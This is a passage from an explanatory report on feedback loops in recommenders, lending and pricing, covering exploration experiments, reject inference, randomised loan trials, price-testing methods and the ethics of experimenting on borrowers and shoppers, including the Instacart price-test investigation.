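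The model trained on exploratory data was less uncertain, meaning that five versions of it disagreed less about what users would like. Its users were also more satisfied, and the difference grew over three months. This is the most direct evidence in this section that a greedy system's own decisions deprive it of useful data. It doesn't establish the loop gain, because the researchers compared two sources of data and didn't follow a particular error from one model to the next.

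In another experiment, the researchers divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the catalogue. Otherwise, a video that became popular through exploration would have appeared in the other group's recommendations too. The exploratory system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. The researchers started counting only after a video had received a set number of positive responses and no longer qualified for a reserved place.

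| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Increase in the number of videos passing this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

Over three months, about 100 videos succeeded without exploration for every 150 that succeeded with it, so the greedy system missed about a third of the potential successes. Some of these videos may have succeeded because the system already had records of the responses they gained during exploration. The gap in the seven-day results also widened over time because creators in the exploratory group began producing more successful videos, so part of the gain came from a change in their behavior. A gentler form of exploration, which ranked videos partly by the model's uncertainty about them, raised the two seven-day figures by only 5%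 to 6%.

Su and colleagues hid a random share of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether a larger choice of videos mattered to them. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew with time. This supports their case for exploration, although the effect of losing existing videos may not be the exact opposite of the effect of gaining new ones. The platform also predicts satisfaction from surveys rather than observing it directly. Su and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chen and others that examined a different benefit, helping users discover new interests.

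### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

A more recent study suggests that very little new data can change a recommender's behaviour for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 experiment on a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week, the platform promoted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. It promoted them only between 1 and 5 a.m., to a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once they had received one.

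About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, not less. The difference was still 3.6% in the eighth week afterwards. Total use rose by about 2% at first, remained about 1% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the reminder provided the missing evidence, which led the model to change their feeds. If so, a single video helped the platform escape a state of incomplete learning. In support, they show that the treatment group's recommendations shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. Viewing of live streams, which the promotion didn't affect,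 stayed the same.

The randomisation makes the rise in late-night use convincing, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers couldn't observe the model's updates. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in recommendations rose by 3.9% and the share of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. People may watch more gaming videos at night, in which case staying up later would change the mix by itself. The theory also predicts the largest changes in the feeds of users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

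Unlike Su and colleagues, the platform trained its models on pooled data from both groups. Anything the models learned from the treatment group could also have changed the control group's feeds, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one. If the explanation is right, users slept less because the loop corrected an error in the model, so predicting more accurately what people will watch is not necessarily better for them.

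### Adjusting for what the system used to predict

A platform can also try to correct its existing records. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, argue that a recommender should estimate how a user would rate an item if it were recommended, regardless of the rating the previous system predicted. Their method adjusts for the previous system's predictions because they influenced which items each user saw.

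A simple way to make such an adjustment is to reweight the records, as a lender can with loans. If the old system showed a documentary mostly to users who were predicted to like it, each of the few other viewers would count as several people.

As with loans, this can't help if the platform never showed the film to anyone it expected to dislike it. A platform has one advantage over a lender whose staff can override the model, because it can store every prediction and ranking that led to a recommendation. But users also decide what to watch for reasons the platform can't observe, and adjusting for the old recommender doesn't remove the resulting bias.

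### Why some biases stop growing

The loops so far involve people's responses, but a model can also produce the labels used to train its successor. For instance, people let software tag their photos, and a company later trains new software on those tags. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) shows that the bias in such a loop stays limited if each model's outputs look like samples from its training data.

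Their example is a set of photos of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, that a model can't tell apart. The model is most often right if it labels every new photo "nurse". If adding these photos doubles the data set, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds of new photos "nurse" keeps the share at 67%, but it is right about 56% of the time instead of 67%.

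Suppose people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the expected bias never moves further from its original level than

δ × (m + k) / m.

This is the earlier formula for a constant push, s/(1 − g), with δ as the push and the model's share of new labels as the gain. The bias is at most 5δ if the model supplies 80% of the new labels, and at most 2δ if it supplies half.

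In an experiment with images that were 50% dogs, the bias barely grew over 90 rounds. The share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the data set grew. The model always output the most likely label, but some image classifiers that fit their training data very closely make errors in roughly the same proportions as the data.

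The result was much worse with photos of activities in which 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was at least 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97%, or 95% when humans supplied half the new labels.

Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted the quotation marks in its output as a sign of repetitive text. When the model chose at random among likely next words, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely passage, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

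The proof assumes that people keep supplying labels from an unchanging population. Imitating the training data also preserves any bias that was already there.

In reject inference, hard cutoff augmentation gives every refused applicant the more likely label, like the model that labels everyone a nurse. Parceling labels a random share as defaulters, like the model that samples. Given the result above, we should expect parceling to be more stable over repeated retraining, although the two methods did almost equally well in the single round tested on Monedo's data. Neither method has a guaranteed limit on its errors about refused applicants, because the proof requires real labels from the same population as the model's labels, and a lender gets real outcomes only from people it accepts. For a group that never gets loans, m is zero and the formula sets no limit.

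### What carries over to credit and prices

| | Recommendations | Loans | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an outcome | Seconds | Months or years | Minutes to weeks |
| Cost of a failed trial | A few moments of a user's time | Lost money for the lender, debt and a default mark for the borrower | A lost sale or a smaller profit |
| What the records lack | Responses to items not shown | Repayment by refused applicants | Sales at other prices |

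The effect of a given loop gain depends on how long each turn of the loop takes. With a gain of 0.9, an error takes between six and seven turns to halve. A platform that retrains daily would halve an error within a week, while a lender that waits two years for outcomes would need about 13 years. A loop with a gain above one would also cause damage much faster on a platform. A lender has more time to notice such a loop but far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

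The finding that greedy decisions leave useful evidence uncollected should also apply to lending. The mechanism is the same, and lenders have stronger reasons not to experiment, since each failed trial harms both the lender and the borrower. The size of the effect doesn't transfer, because a platform that overlooks a third of potentially successful videos is choosing from billions for a limited number of places, whereas a lender with enough capital can approve every applicant it expects to be profitable. The simulations of changing tastes are also of little use for understanding borrowers, because seeing a video may make someone like similar ones, but being offered a loan doesn't make them better at repaying it.

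Lenders could split their training data in the same way. A lender that approves some applicants at random could train one model with those loans and one without, then compare both on a new set of randomly approved loans. It would have to wait for the loans to mature. To detect a small difference, it would also need many more of them than Monedo had.

Sellers get results almost as quickly as platforms do, but they have more trouble keeping test groups separate. If an airline offers a discount to half the customers for a flight, those customers take seats that the other half could have bought, so the discount affects sales in both groups. The airline would do better to assign whole flights to each pricing system and train each system only on data from its own flights. Even then, a rival airline might respond to the lower fares by cutting its own fares on every route, which would change the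 results for both systems.

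## Does deliberate randomness break the loop, and what does it cost?

A lender can break the loop caused by missing outcomes by randomly approving, with known probabilities, some applicants it would otherwise refuse. The lender in the earlier examples earns 18 on a repaid loan and loses 100 on a default, so 200 of these random approvals would cost it about 1,120 if four in five borrowers repay, and make a profit if nine in ten do. Sellers can also deliberately vary their prices to learn about demand. Randomness does much less to break loops in which the decision itself changes the outcome.

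### How a few random loans correct the records

The lender in the earlier example stopped lending to a segment after four defaults in 20 loans, although 90% of the segment would repay. Its estimate of the repayment rate stayed at 80% after every retraining, a loop gain of 1. Suppose it now approves a random 5% of the next 1,000 applicants from that segment. On average, 45 of those 50 borrowers repay. The lender then has 61 repayments in 70 loans, or 87.1%, which is above the break-even rate of 84.7%, so it starts lending to the segment again. The error has fallen from 10 percentage points to 2.9, a loop gain of 0.29.

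The lottery also tells the lender each applicant's propensity, the probability of getting a loan. It can then estimate how all its applicants would repay:

estimated repayment rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/propensity over all repaid loans,

where N is the number of applicants. This is the inverse-propensity estimate.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. The lender approves all 6,000 above its cutoff, and 5,400 of them repay. It also approves a random 1% of the 4,000 below the cutoff, and 30 of those 40 repay. To estimate how many applicants would repay if everyone got a loan, the lender counts each ordinary loan once and each random loan 100 times. This gives 5,400 + 3,000 = 8,400 repayments, or 84%. The estimate is right on average because each applicant below the cutoff has a 1 in 100 chance of being counted 100 times.

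The estimate for all 10,000 applicants is also noisy. One more default among the 40 would lower it by one percentage point. The table shows the usual 95% margin of error for the group below the cutoff, assuming 75% of its members would repay.

| Share approved at random | Weight of each loan | Number of loans | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | ±13 points |
| 5% | 20 | 200 | ±6 points |
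| 20% | 5 | 800 | ±3 points |

The noise comes mostly from the small number of loans. A lender with 400,000 refused applicants could approve 1% of them, give each loan the same weight of 100, and have a margin of error of only 1.3 percentage points.

Chance variation in the number of loans adds more noise, which the lender can remove. If the lottery happened to produce 48 loans instead of 40, and 36 of the borrowers repaid, the formula would give 3,600 repayers among the 4,000 applicants, or 90%. Dividing by the total weight of 4,800 instead gives 75%, the borrowers' actual repayment rate.

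The large weights can also make a model unstable if the lender trains with them. By a standard formula, the 6,040 weighted loans carry about as much information about the whole population as 246 loans chosen at random. A lender that trusts the form of its model can train without the weights, because approval depended only on recorded features and the lottery, and use the weights only for testing.

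### Which refused applicants to try

The simplest method approves a fixed share of applicants below the cutoff. The lender can save money by making more of its trial loans just below the cutoff, where mistakes cost less. Suppose it would otherwise refuse 200 applicants with a predicted repayment rate of 83%, 200 at 75% and 200 at 60%. The table compares the expected losses from three ways of making 30 trial loans, assuming the predictions are right.

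| Rule | Loans at 83% | Loans at 75% | Loans at 60% | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 5% of everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 428 |
| Approve 7.5%, but nobody below 75% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 203 |
| Approve 10%, 4% and 1% | 20 | 8 | 2 | 192 |

The last row is a randomised policy, in which the chance of approval rises gradually with the prediction. Every group has some chance of approval, but the lender has only two loans from which to learn about the riskiest applicants. Kilbertus and others studied random exploration under selective labels in 2020, assuming that the population of applicants stays the same.

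The middle row is a form of bounded exploration, which Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*. They also prove that a lender that never explores can set its cutoff too high. In their model, the lender scores each applicant, then estimates the centre of repayers' scores and the centre of defaulters' scores. Because it learns outcomes only for applicants above its cutoff, it overestimates both centres, and more data of the same kind don't correct this.

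In one of their simulations, the true centres are 10 for repayers and 7 for defaulters, but the lender starts by believing they are 11 and 8. If the two groups are equally large and equally spread out, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best cutoff is halfway between the centres. The lender therefore uses 9.5 instead of 8.5, and refuses people who score between the two even though they would probably repay.

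This theorem is compatible with the earlier finding that a logistic regression can stay accurate when a lender trains it only on granted loans, because the two models estimate different things. Logistic regression estimates the share of people who repay at each score, which a cutoff doesn't distort. Yang and colleagues' lender estimates how scores are distributed among repayers, and a cutoff removes low scores from its data. A lender that allowed for those missing scores could avoid much of the error, so the theorem doesn't mean that every greedy lender is too strict.

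In this method, the lender approves everyone above the cutoff and a random share of applicants in a band below it. It sets the bottom of the band so that, if its current estimate is right, half the defaulters in the band will score below the estimated median for all defaulters. Suppose the lender estimates that defaulters' scores follow a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the cutoff is 8.5. The band then runs from 5.5 to 8.5. If more than half of the defaulters in it score below 7, the estimate was too high and the lender lowers it. A more cautious lender can track the 60th percentile of defaulters' scores instead of the median, which raises the bottom of the band to about 6.5.

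Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if each group's scores have a single peak, the lender keeps exploring, and the cutoff stays between the reference points for the two groups. The proof also assumes that the lender knows each curve's shape and has to estimate only one number, such as its centre. In their simulations, exploring without a lower limit corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions. Exploring only within a band below the cutoff did better when mistakes further below the cutoff counted for more. When predicting income from real census data, the algorithm still misjudged a group that had only 1,080 high earners.

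A lender can also explore with smaller loans, which cost less but provide less information about who would repay a large one. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay a large loan and 20 would not, but half of those 20 would repay a small one. If the lender gives all 100 small loans, it sees 90 repayments, which makes the group look profitable. If it knows that only half of the people who would default on a large loan also default on a small one, it can double the ten defaults and correctly estimate 20. Otherwise it will lend too freely. Yang and colleagues prove, in a model with two rounds of decisions, that small loans slow down learning but can reduce the total cost.

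### Giving little-known applicants the benefit of the doubt

A lottery can waste loans on segments the lender already understands. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm instead favours applicants about whom the model has little evidence. It temporarily adds each new applicant to the training data with the label "repaid", retrains the model, and approves the applicant if the retrained model predicts repayment.

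Suppose the lender counts this invented record as ten repayments. A segment with 16 repayments in 20 loans then appears to have 26 in 30, or 86.7%, and the lender lends to it again. A segment with 160 in 200 rises only to 170 in 210, or 81%, and the lender still refuses it. If the first segment keeps repaying at 80%, its apparent rate falls enough after about 33 loans that the lender stops lending to it.

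The drawback is more wrongful approvals, especially early on. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce them by giving the optimistic label only to applicants whom a second model classifies as promising. The paper trains that model on a version of the data that hides, as far as possible, the differences between accepted applicants and applicants in general.

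On census data in which 24% of people were in the favourable class, the ordinary model found 59% of them and the second model found 83%. But only 31% of the people the second model picked were in that class, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The second model would be a very poor lending rule by itself, so Gal and colleagues use it only as a filter. The combined method made fewer mistakes than optimistic labels alone on all three data sets.

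Both papers count a good loan as a gain of 1 and a bad one as a loss of 1, so their lender breaks even when half its borrowers repay. A lender that gains 18 on a good loan and loses 100 on a bad one should be much less optimistic. The basic method also doesn't approve applicants at random, so the lender can't use inverse-propensity weights to estimate how often the people it still refuses would have repaid.

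### How sellers can keep their prices informative

For a seller, the risk is that prices settle before the data have revealed enough about demand. Den Boer and Zwart propose controlled variance pricing, which adds one restriction to the greedy policy. The seller charges the price that looks best unless it is too close to the average of its past prices. In that case, it charges the best-looking price outside a "taboo interval" around the average. After t periods, the interval extends on each side of the average by

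√(c × [(t + 1)^α − t^α] × (t + 1)/t).

Here c sets the width of the interval and α controls how quickly it shrinks. With c at 4 and α at about one half, the distance is 0.45 after 100 periods and 0.25 after 1,000.

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has found its best price, 15, and that its average price is also 15. After 100 weeks, the rule makes it charge about 0.45 above or below 15, which costs it about 1 a week out of revenue of 1,125. The shop that got stuck at 10 was losing 125 a week.

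Den Boer and Zwart prove that the estimates converge to the true values and that total lost revenue grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of periods. A seller that loses 100 in its first 100 weeks would lose roughly 1,000 in its first 10,000 weeks, so its average weekly loss would fall from 1 to about 0.1. In several versions of the problem, no method can make the loss grow more slowly than the square root.

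In simulations with six kinds of demand and three values of c, controlled variance pricing lost between 0.2% and 5% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods. In five of the six cases, it beat a rival method that sets aside periods for experiments and learns only from those. Learning was much more expensive at first. In one case, the seller lost about 18% of its revenue over the first ten periods.

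The proofs assume a single seller that has the right formula for demand, faces stable conditions and never runs out of stock. Varying the number of reserved seats wouldn't by itself fix the airline's problem in the earlier example, because its model left out flexible customers. The method also has no random element, so two rival shops with the same records might move their prices together. Light and Wang's results show that such correlated experiments can lead both to charge too much, a problem that independent random price changes avoid.

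In *Dynamic Service Fee Pricing under Strategic Behavior*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu do use random changes, in the fee a platform charges on each sale. The platform, which could be a ride-hailing service, sees only the final price and the number of sales. On a rainy evening both may rise, so someone using a simple regression might conclude that people want more rides when prices are higher. The random part of the fee has nothing to do with the rain. If a fee that is £1 higher by chance raises the price passengers pay by 60p and reduces the number of rides by 30, then each £1 increase in price reduces demand by 50 rides. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

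The random part shrinks as data accumulate. Its standard deviation is 1 at the start of each learning period and falls to 0.5 by the 16th round and 0.1 by the 10,000th. Each learning period is twice as long as the last, and the platform updates its estimates only between periods. The long wait for an update discourages buyers from holding back now to get lower fees later.

Ai and colleagues also find that the platform doesn't need to add noise if supply already varies at random, for example because the number of drivers on the road changes. The platform's losses then grow roughly with the logarithm of time, much more slowly than the square root of time. Their results assume that demand is linear, that the platform can observe supply, and that buyers care less about the future than the platform does.

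Another approach, posterior sampling, randomises over beliefs. Mohammadi tested it on the simulated florist that never bid under the greedy policy, because it gave search advertisements only a 2% chance of working. The florist draws one of the possible markets at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if that market were real. With one draw a season, the florist first bid after 50 seasons on average, since each draw had a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a bid. Drawing afresh in every period reduced the wait to about three seasons.

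Experiments can also mislead a seller if customers respond to them. When the florist's discount kept changing, some simulated customers waited for a better one. The florist recorded them as uninterested and so underestimated its market. Keeping one discount for the whole season stopped the waiting, but cost 5.9% of the best possible revenue in a weak market and nothing in a strong one.

### What a trial of 200 loans costs

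At the payoffs above, the lender earns an average of 118p − 100 per loan, where p is the repayment rate. Suppose it makes 200 loans to a segment it has been refusing, and continues lending to that segment only if at least 170 borrowers repay, which is just above break-even.

| True repayment rate | Average result per loan | Average result of the trial | Chance of the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
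| 80% | −5.6 | −1,120 | 4% |
| 86% | +1.5 | +296 | 30% |
| 90% | +6.2 | +1,240 | 1% |

The trial distinguishes an 80% segment from a 90% one well, because the observed rate will usually be within 5.5 points of the true rate at 80% and within about 4 points at 90%. It is poor at showing whether an 86% segment is above break-even, because the difference is only 1.25 points. The lender would need about 2,900 loans to reduce the margin of error to that size, and would gain little because each loan at 86% earns only 1.5.

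Some trials will also lose more than the average. If the true rate is 80%, about one trial in 40 will lose more than 2,400. Losses rise quickly in riskier groups. Two-thirds of the loans Monedo approved without scoring went bad, and at these payoffs such loans would lose about 60 each.

Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how many people will apply later. Suppose the segment's true rate is either 80% or 90%, and 1,000 more people will apply after the trial. If the rate is 90%, lending to them all would earn 6,200. The trial then pays for itself on average if there is at least about a 13% chance that the rate is 90%, or 16% if a lender misled by a lucky trial would keep lending to all 1,000. With only 200 later applicants, the chance has to be at least about 31%. A purely commercial lender therefore has less reason to explore small segments, which are most likely to suffer from an unlucky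 start.

If the lender thinks both repayment rates are equally likely, the trial costs nothing on average, because the profit at 90% slightly exceeds the loss at 80%. The lender would then estimate the segment's repayment rate at 85%, so even a greedy lender would make the loans. Exploration has a cost only when the lender has reason to think the segment is unprofitable.

### Random approvals in South Africa

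A South African lender tried something similar in 2004, as described in *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008). Loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants for small loans at 200% a year. They approved 1,405, ruled out 705 as clearly unsuitable, and considered the other 787 borderline. They would normally have refused the borderline applicants, but a computer selected 325 of them for approval, giving those with better credit scores a 50% chance and the rest a 25% chance.

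Only 53% of the selected applicants got a loan. Branch staff made the final decision, and part of branch managers' pay depended on how well loans performed. Among the 172 borderline applicants who borrowed, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new borrowers. With so few loans, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points, so the two groups' true repayment rates could be equal or more than 10 points apart.

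The borderline loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than the ordinary ones. Their 71.5% repayment rate would ruin the lender in the previous example, but this lender collected 1,470 over four months on a loan of 1,000. Even if defaulters had paid nothing, it would have broken even at a repayment rate of about 68%, before staff costs.

Karlan and Zinman also followed the applicants, comparing everyone selected for approval with everyone not selected. Six to twelve months later, the selected group was 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 5.8 points less likely to report that someone in the household had gone hungry. Borrowers may have used the money to fix problems, such as a broken-down car, that would have kept them from getting to work. The selected group also did somewhat worse on a combined measure of stress and depression. Since only about half of the group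 borrowed, the effects on borrowers were probably about twice as large.

Applicants selected in the trial were also 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score about a year later and 6.7 percentage points more likely after two years, and their scores were no lower. This is direct evidence that approving a loan can fill in a thin credit file, as the earlier section on refusals suggested.

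The trial provides no training data on repayment by the 705 people whom staff ruled out, because they had no chance of a loan. The 172 borrowers may also have been safer than the other borderline applicants, because staff turned down almost half of those the computer selected. The lender knew the probability that the computer would choose each person, but not the probability that staff would agree. If staff had useful private information, inverse-propensity weights based only on the computer's lottery would therefore make repayment estimates too optimistic.

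The trial also doesn't show what happens when a lender retrains its model on such loans. The lender merged into a bank holding company in 2005, before it could use the results. Monedo's random loans date from 2019 or earlier, so neither case shows how common such trials are among lenders today.

### An exploratory algorithm for choosing whom to interview

Employers have a similar problem, because they learn how well applicants interview only if they invite them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used 88,666 applications to a large American company to compare its recruiters with two algorithms. A greedy algorithm chose the applicants who seemed most likely to be hired if interviewed. An upper confidence bound algorithm gave a bonus to applicants whose prospects were uncertain. Both kept learning from new outcomes.

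| Who chooses | Share of chosen applicants hired | Share of chosen applicants who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Greedy algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploratory algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The figures for the algorithms in the middle column are estimates, because the company had not interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues used inverse-propensity weights, but had to estimate the propensities from recruiters' past decisions because interviews were not assigned by lottery. This works only if outcomes are missing at random, which is fairly plausible here, since recruiters saw little beyond the application and didn't meet the applicants.

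The researchers also used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters were good at spotting talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have picked better people than the lenient ones, but they didn't.

The exploratory algorithm did much better than the recruiters, but its hiring rate was 5 percentage points below the greedy algorithm's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the benefits of exploration outweighed its downsides during the roughly three years of data. It was also not a live trial, so each algorithm could learn about an applicant it chose only if the company had actually interviewed that person. This probably limited the exploratory algorithm most, because recruiters had often passed over the applicants it could learn most from.

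### Late defaults and changing economies

A lender may have to wait years for the results of a trial. If it makes 100 trial loans a month and each lasts two years, it will have made 2,400 before the first one is complete. At an 80% repayment rate, it would lose about 13,400 on those loans. The lender should therefore fix the size of the trial in advance.

Optimistic labels are even riskier when outcomes are slow to arrive. If 1,000 people a year apply from a segment the algorithm has decided to try, it could approve 2,000 of them before real outcomes began to outweigh the optimistic labels. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that outcomes arrive immediately and leave delays to other work.

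Shorter loans produce results sooner, as the four-month loans in South Africa did, but people may repay longer loans differently. Early missed payments can also be a warning, but an incomplete one, as the late effects in the Mexican credit card experiment showed.

The economy may change before the results arrive. Pacchiano and colleagues allow the mix of applicants to change, but assume that people with the same features always repay at the same rate. A recession violates that assumption. If a lender tested a segment in good times, found a 90% repayment rate and stopped exploring, that estimate could later prove too high. As long as the lender approves the segment, it will see the new defaults. But if a trial in bad times led the lender to refuse everyone in the segment, it will never see the recovery.

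The remedy is to keep exploring at a low rate. An earlier version of *Hiring as Exploration* reports that exploratory algorithms learned more effectively when the researchers simulated changes in applicants' prospects. But many of the pricing and lending methods above explore less over time, which makes sense only if conditions are stable. A small continuing trial can still miss changes. With 50 loans a year, the margin of error around a 90% repayment rate is about 8 points, so the lender would probably not notice a fall to 85% within a year.

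### Competitors who learn for free

A successful trial also helps the lender's rivals, who can see the new borrowers' credit records and offer them cheaper loans without paying for the experiment. In South Africa, having a credit score raised an applicant's chance of approval by 19%.

Suppose rivals take three-quarters of the 1,000 later applicants in the costed example. The trial is then worthwhile for the lender only if the segment has at least about a 29% chance of being good, instead of 13%. A lender might reasonably decide against a trial that would benefit lenders and borrowers as a whole. Several lenders could solve this by sharing the cost and the results, or a public body could pay for part of the trial.

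The first lender still keeps some advantage. A rival can see that a borrower has repaid, but may not know that the borrower was part of a random trial or which features the lender used to define the segment. That would make it harder for the rival to copy the lender's conclusion about people who haven't borrowed yet.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Random approvals show how people repay only under the terms the lender offers them. In the earlier example, a lender charged 14% because it predicted a 12% default rate, but the interest rate itself caused 7 of those 12 points. If the lender approved applicants at random and charged them all 14%, the default rate would still be 12% and the prediction would look correct.

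To measure the effect of its interest rate, the lender has to randomise the rate. If it charged half of its borrowers 10% and the other half 14%, it would see default rates of about 10% and 12%, and could infer that each extra percentage point of interest raises the default rate by half a point. It would need about 3,800 borrowers at each rate for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Raising rates can also hurt the lender. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, a South African lender found that rates above its standard ones reduced both borrowing and repayment.

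Measuring the effect doesn't remove it. If the lender keeps its old pricing rule and goes on retraining, it will still end up at 14%. It has to change the rule, for example by comparing the profit it would make at several rates after accounting for the defaults each rate would cause.

A trial can also miss effects that appear only when a decision applies to everyone. A lender that cuts its rate for 200 randomly chosen borrowers won't learn how many safer applicants a public cut would attract, or whether its rivals would match it. To find out, the lender would have to vary the advertised rate across whole towns or regions, which would give it far fewer independent comparisons for the same number of loans.

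## Is it acceptable to experiment on borrowers and shoppers?

Experiments in lending and pricing can cost borrowers and shoppers money, as well as the lenders and sellers who run them. A borrower who can't repay a trial loan is left in debt, and one shopper in a price test may pay more than another. Trial loans are easier to defend than trial price rises, because the borrower gets something they asked for and the results may help similar people later. That defence is much weaker if the lender already has good evidence that the loans will fail. The best-documented case involving shoppers is Instacart, an American grocery-delivery platform that ended its price tests in December 2025 after an outside investigation.

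### Refusing people is also a decision made on thin evidence

In the earlier example, the lender abandoned a segment after four defaults in 20 loans, although 90% of its members would repay. A trial of 50 loans would lead to about five defaults. If the results led the lender to reopen the segment and lend to the next 1,000 applicants, about 900 would repay and 100 would default. Without the trial, the lender would refuse all 1,000, and they didn't agree to that either. Refusal can do harm: in the South African trial, applicants selected for approval were later more likely to have a job and less likely to report hunger at home.

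An opponent can reply that a lender has no duty to lend but is responsible for the debts it helps create. The strength of this reply depends on what the lender could have foreseen. Medical researchers have a similar problem, and many hold that they should assign treatments at random only when experts are unsure which is better, which is called equipoise. After 16 repayments in 20 loans, the true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The break-even rate of 84.7% is inside that range, so the lender is unsure whether the loans will break even. After 1,600 repayments in 2,000 loans, the range is about 78% to 82%, which is entirely below the break-even rate, so the lender is no longer unsure.

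Monedo's random approvals would have failed this test for many applicants. Two-thirds of those loans went bad, though Monedo would have accepted some of the borrowers anyway. The borrowers who fell behind gained little from the evidence their loans produced on reject inference.

### Consent and unequal treatment

Borrowers choose to apply for their loans, but their consent isn't fully informed when the lender knows something they don't, such as that its model gives them a 25% chance of default. Someone who knew that might borrow less, or not at all. The lender can fix this by disclosing what it knows.

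The complaint that a lottery treats identical people differently is harder to answer. Nothing about a refused applicant explains why someone with the same record got a loan. The usual response is that a cutoff is arbitrary too. A lender with an 85% cutoff accepts an applicant whose predicted chance of repayment is 85.1% and refuses one at 84.9%, although no credit model is that precise. This response is convincing for applicants close to the cutoff, but an applicant far below it who wins a loan may end up worse off than one who is refused.

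The optimistic algorithm in the previous section automatically approves people from little-known segments, so it experiments on borrowers without anyone choosing them for a trial. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) call the ethical questions about autonomous experimentation urgent because they concern infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport. In lending, a person would have to set limits in advance, including how many loans may fail before the algorithm stops.

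Such an algorithm also changes which borrowers bear the risk. Suppose a lender refuses 9,000 people from a well-documented group and 1,000 from a group with thin credit files, and has money for 100 trial loans. A lottery would give the small group about ten. An algorithm that favors applicants whose risk is most uncertain might give it all 100. If a quarter of the borrowers default, the small group has 25 defaults instead of two or three. It also gets 75 successful loans and enough data for the lender to judge its members properly, which ten loans wouldn't provide. Concentrating the loans this way is defensible if the lender uses what it learns to lend to that group, but much less so if the results mainly improve decisions about other people.

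### What the Instacart investigation measured

In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments. It advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Its website also said, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, compared the prices shoppers saw in September 2025. In each of five tests, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from one Safeway or Target store to their baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 provided usable data. Prices differed between participants for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied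 by about 7%.

The investigators calculated that this could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends. That is close to a worst case, because a family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. The gap between the two was 4.5% to 8.4% in the five stores. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random for each test, much of the difference would even out.

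It's also unclear how many people paid extra, because the study didn't compare Instacart's prices with those on the shelf. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a price of $4.89 for a box of crackers, 22% saw $4.69 and the rest saw $4.31 or $3.99. If the normal price was $4.89, 38% of shoppers were offered a discount, but if it was $3.99, 92% were overcharged. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price, which fits a normal price of $4.89.

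The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. With 193 people spread over five tests, they could have missed a small link, but the result is consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers at random. The company also said, however, that brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

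Two findings are harder to defend as ordinary market research. Shoppers at one Safeway were all offered a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some were shown a bigger discount than others. Instacart also said retailers control their own prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with the company. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large to make that charge.

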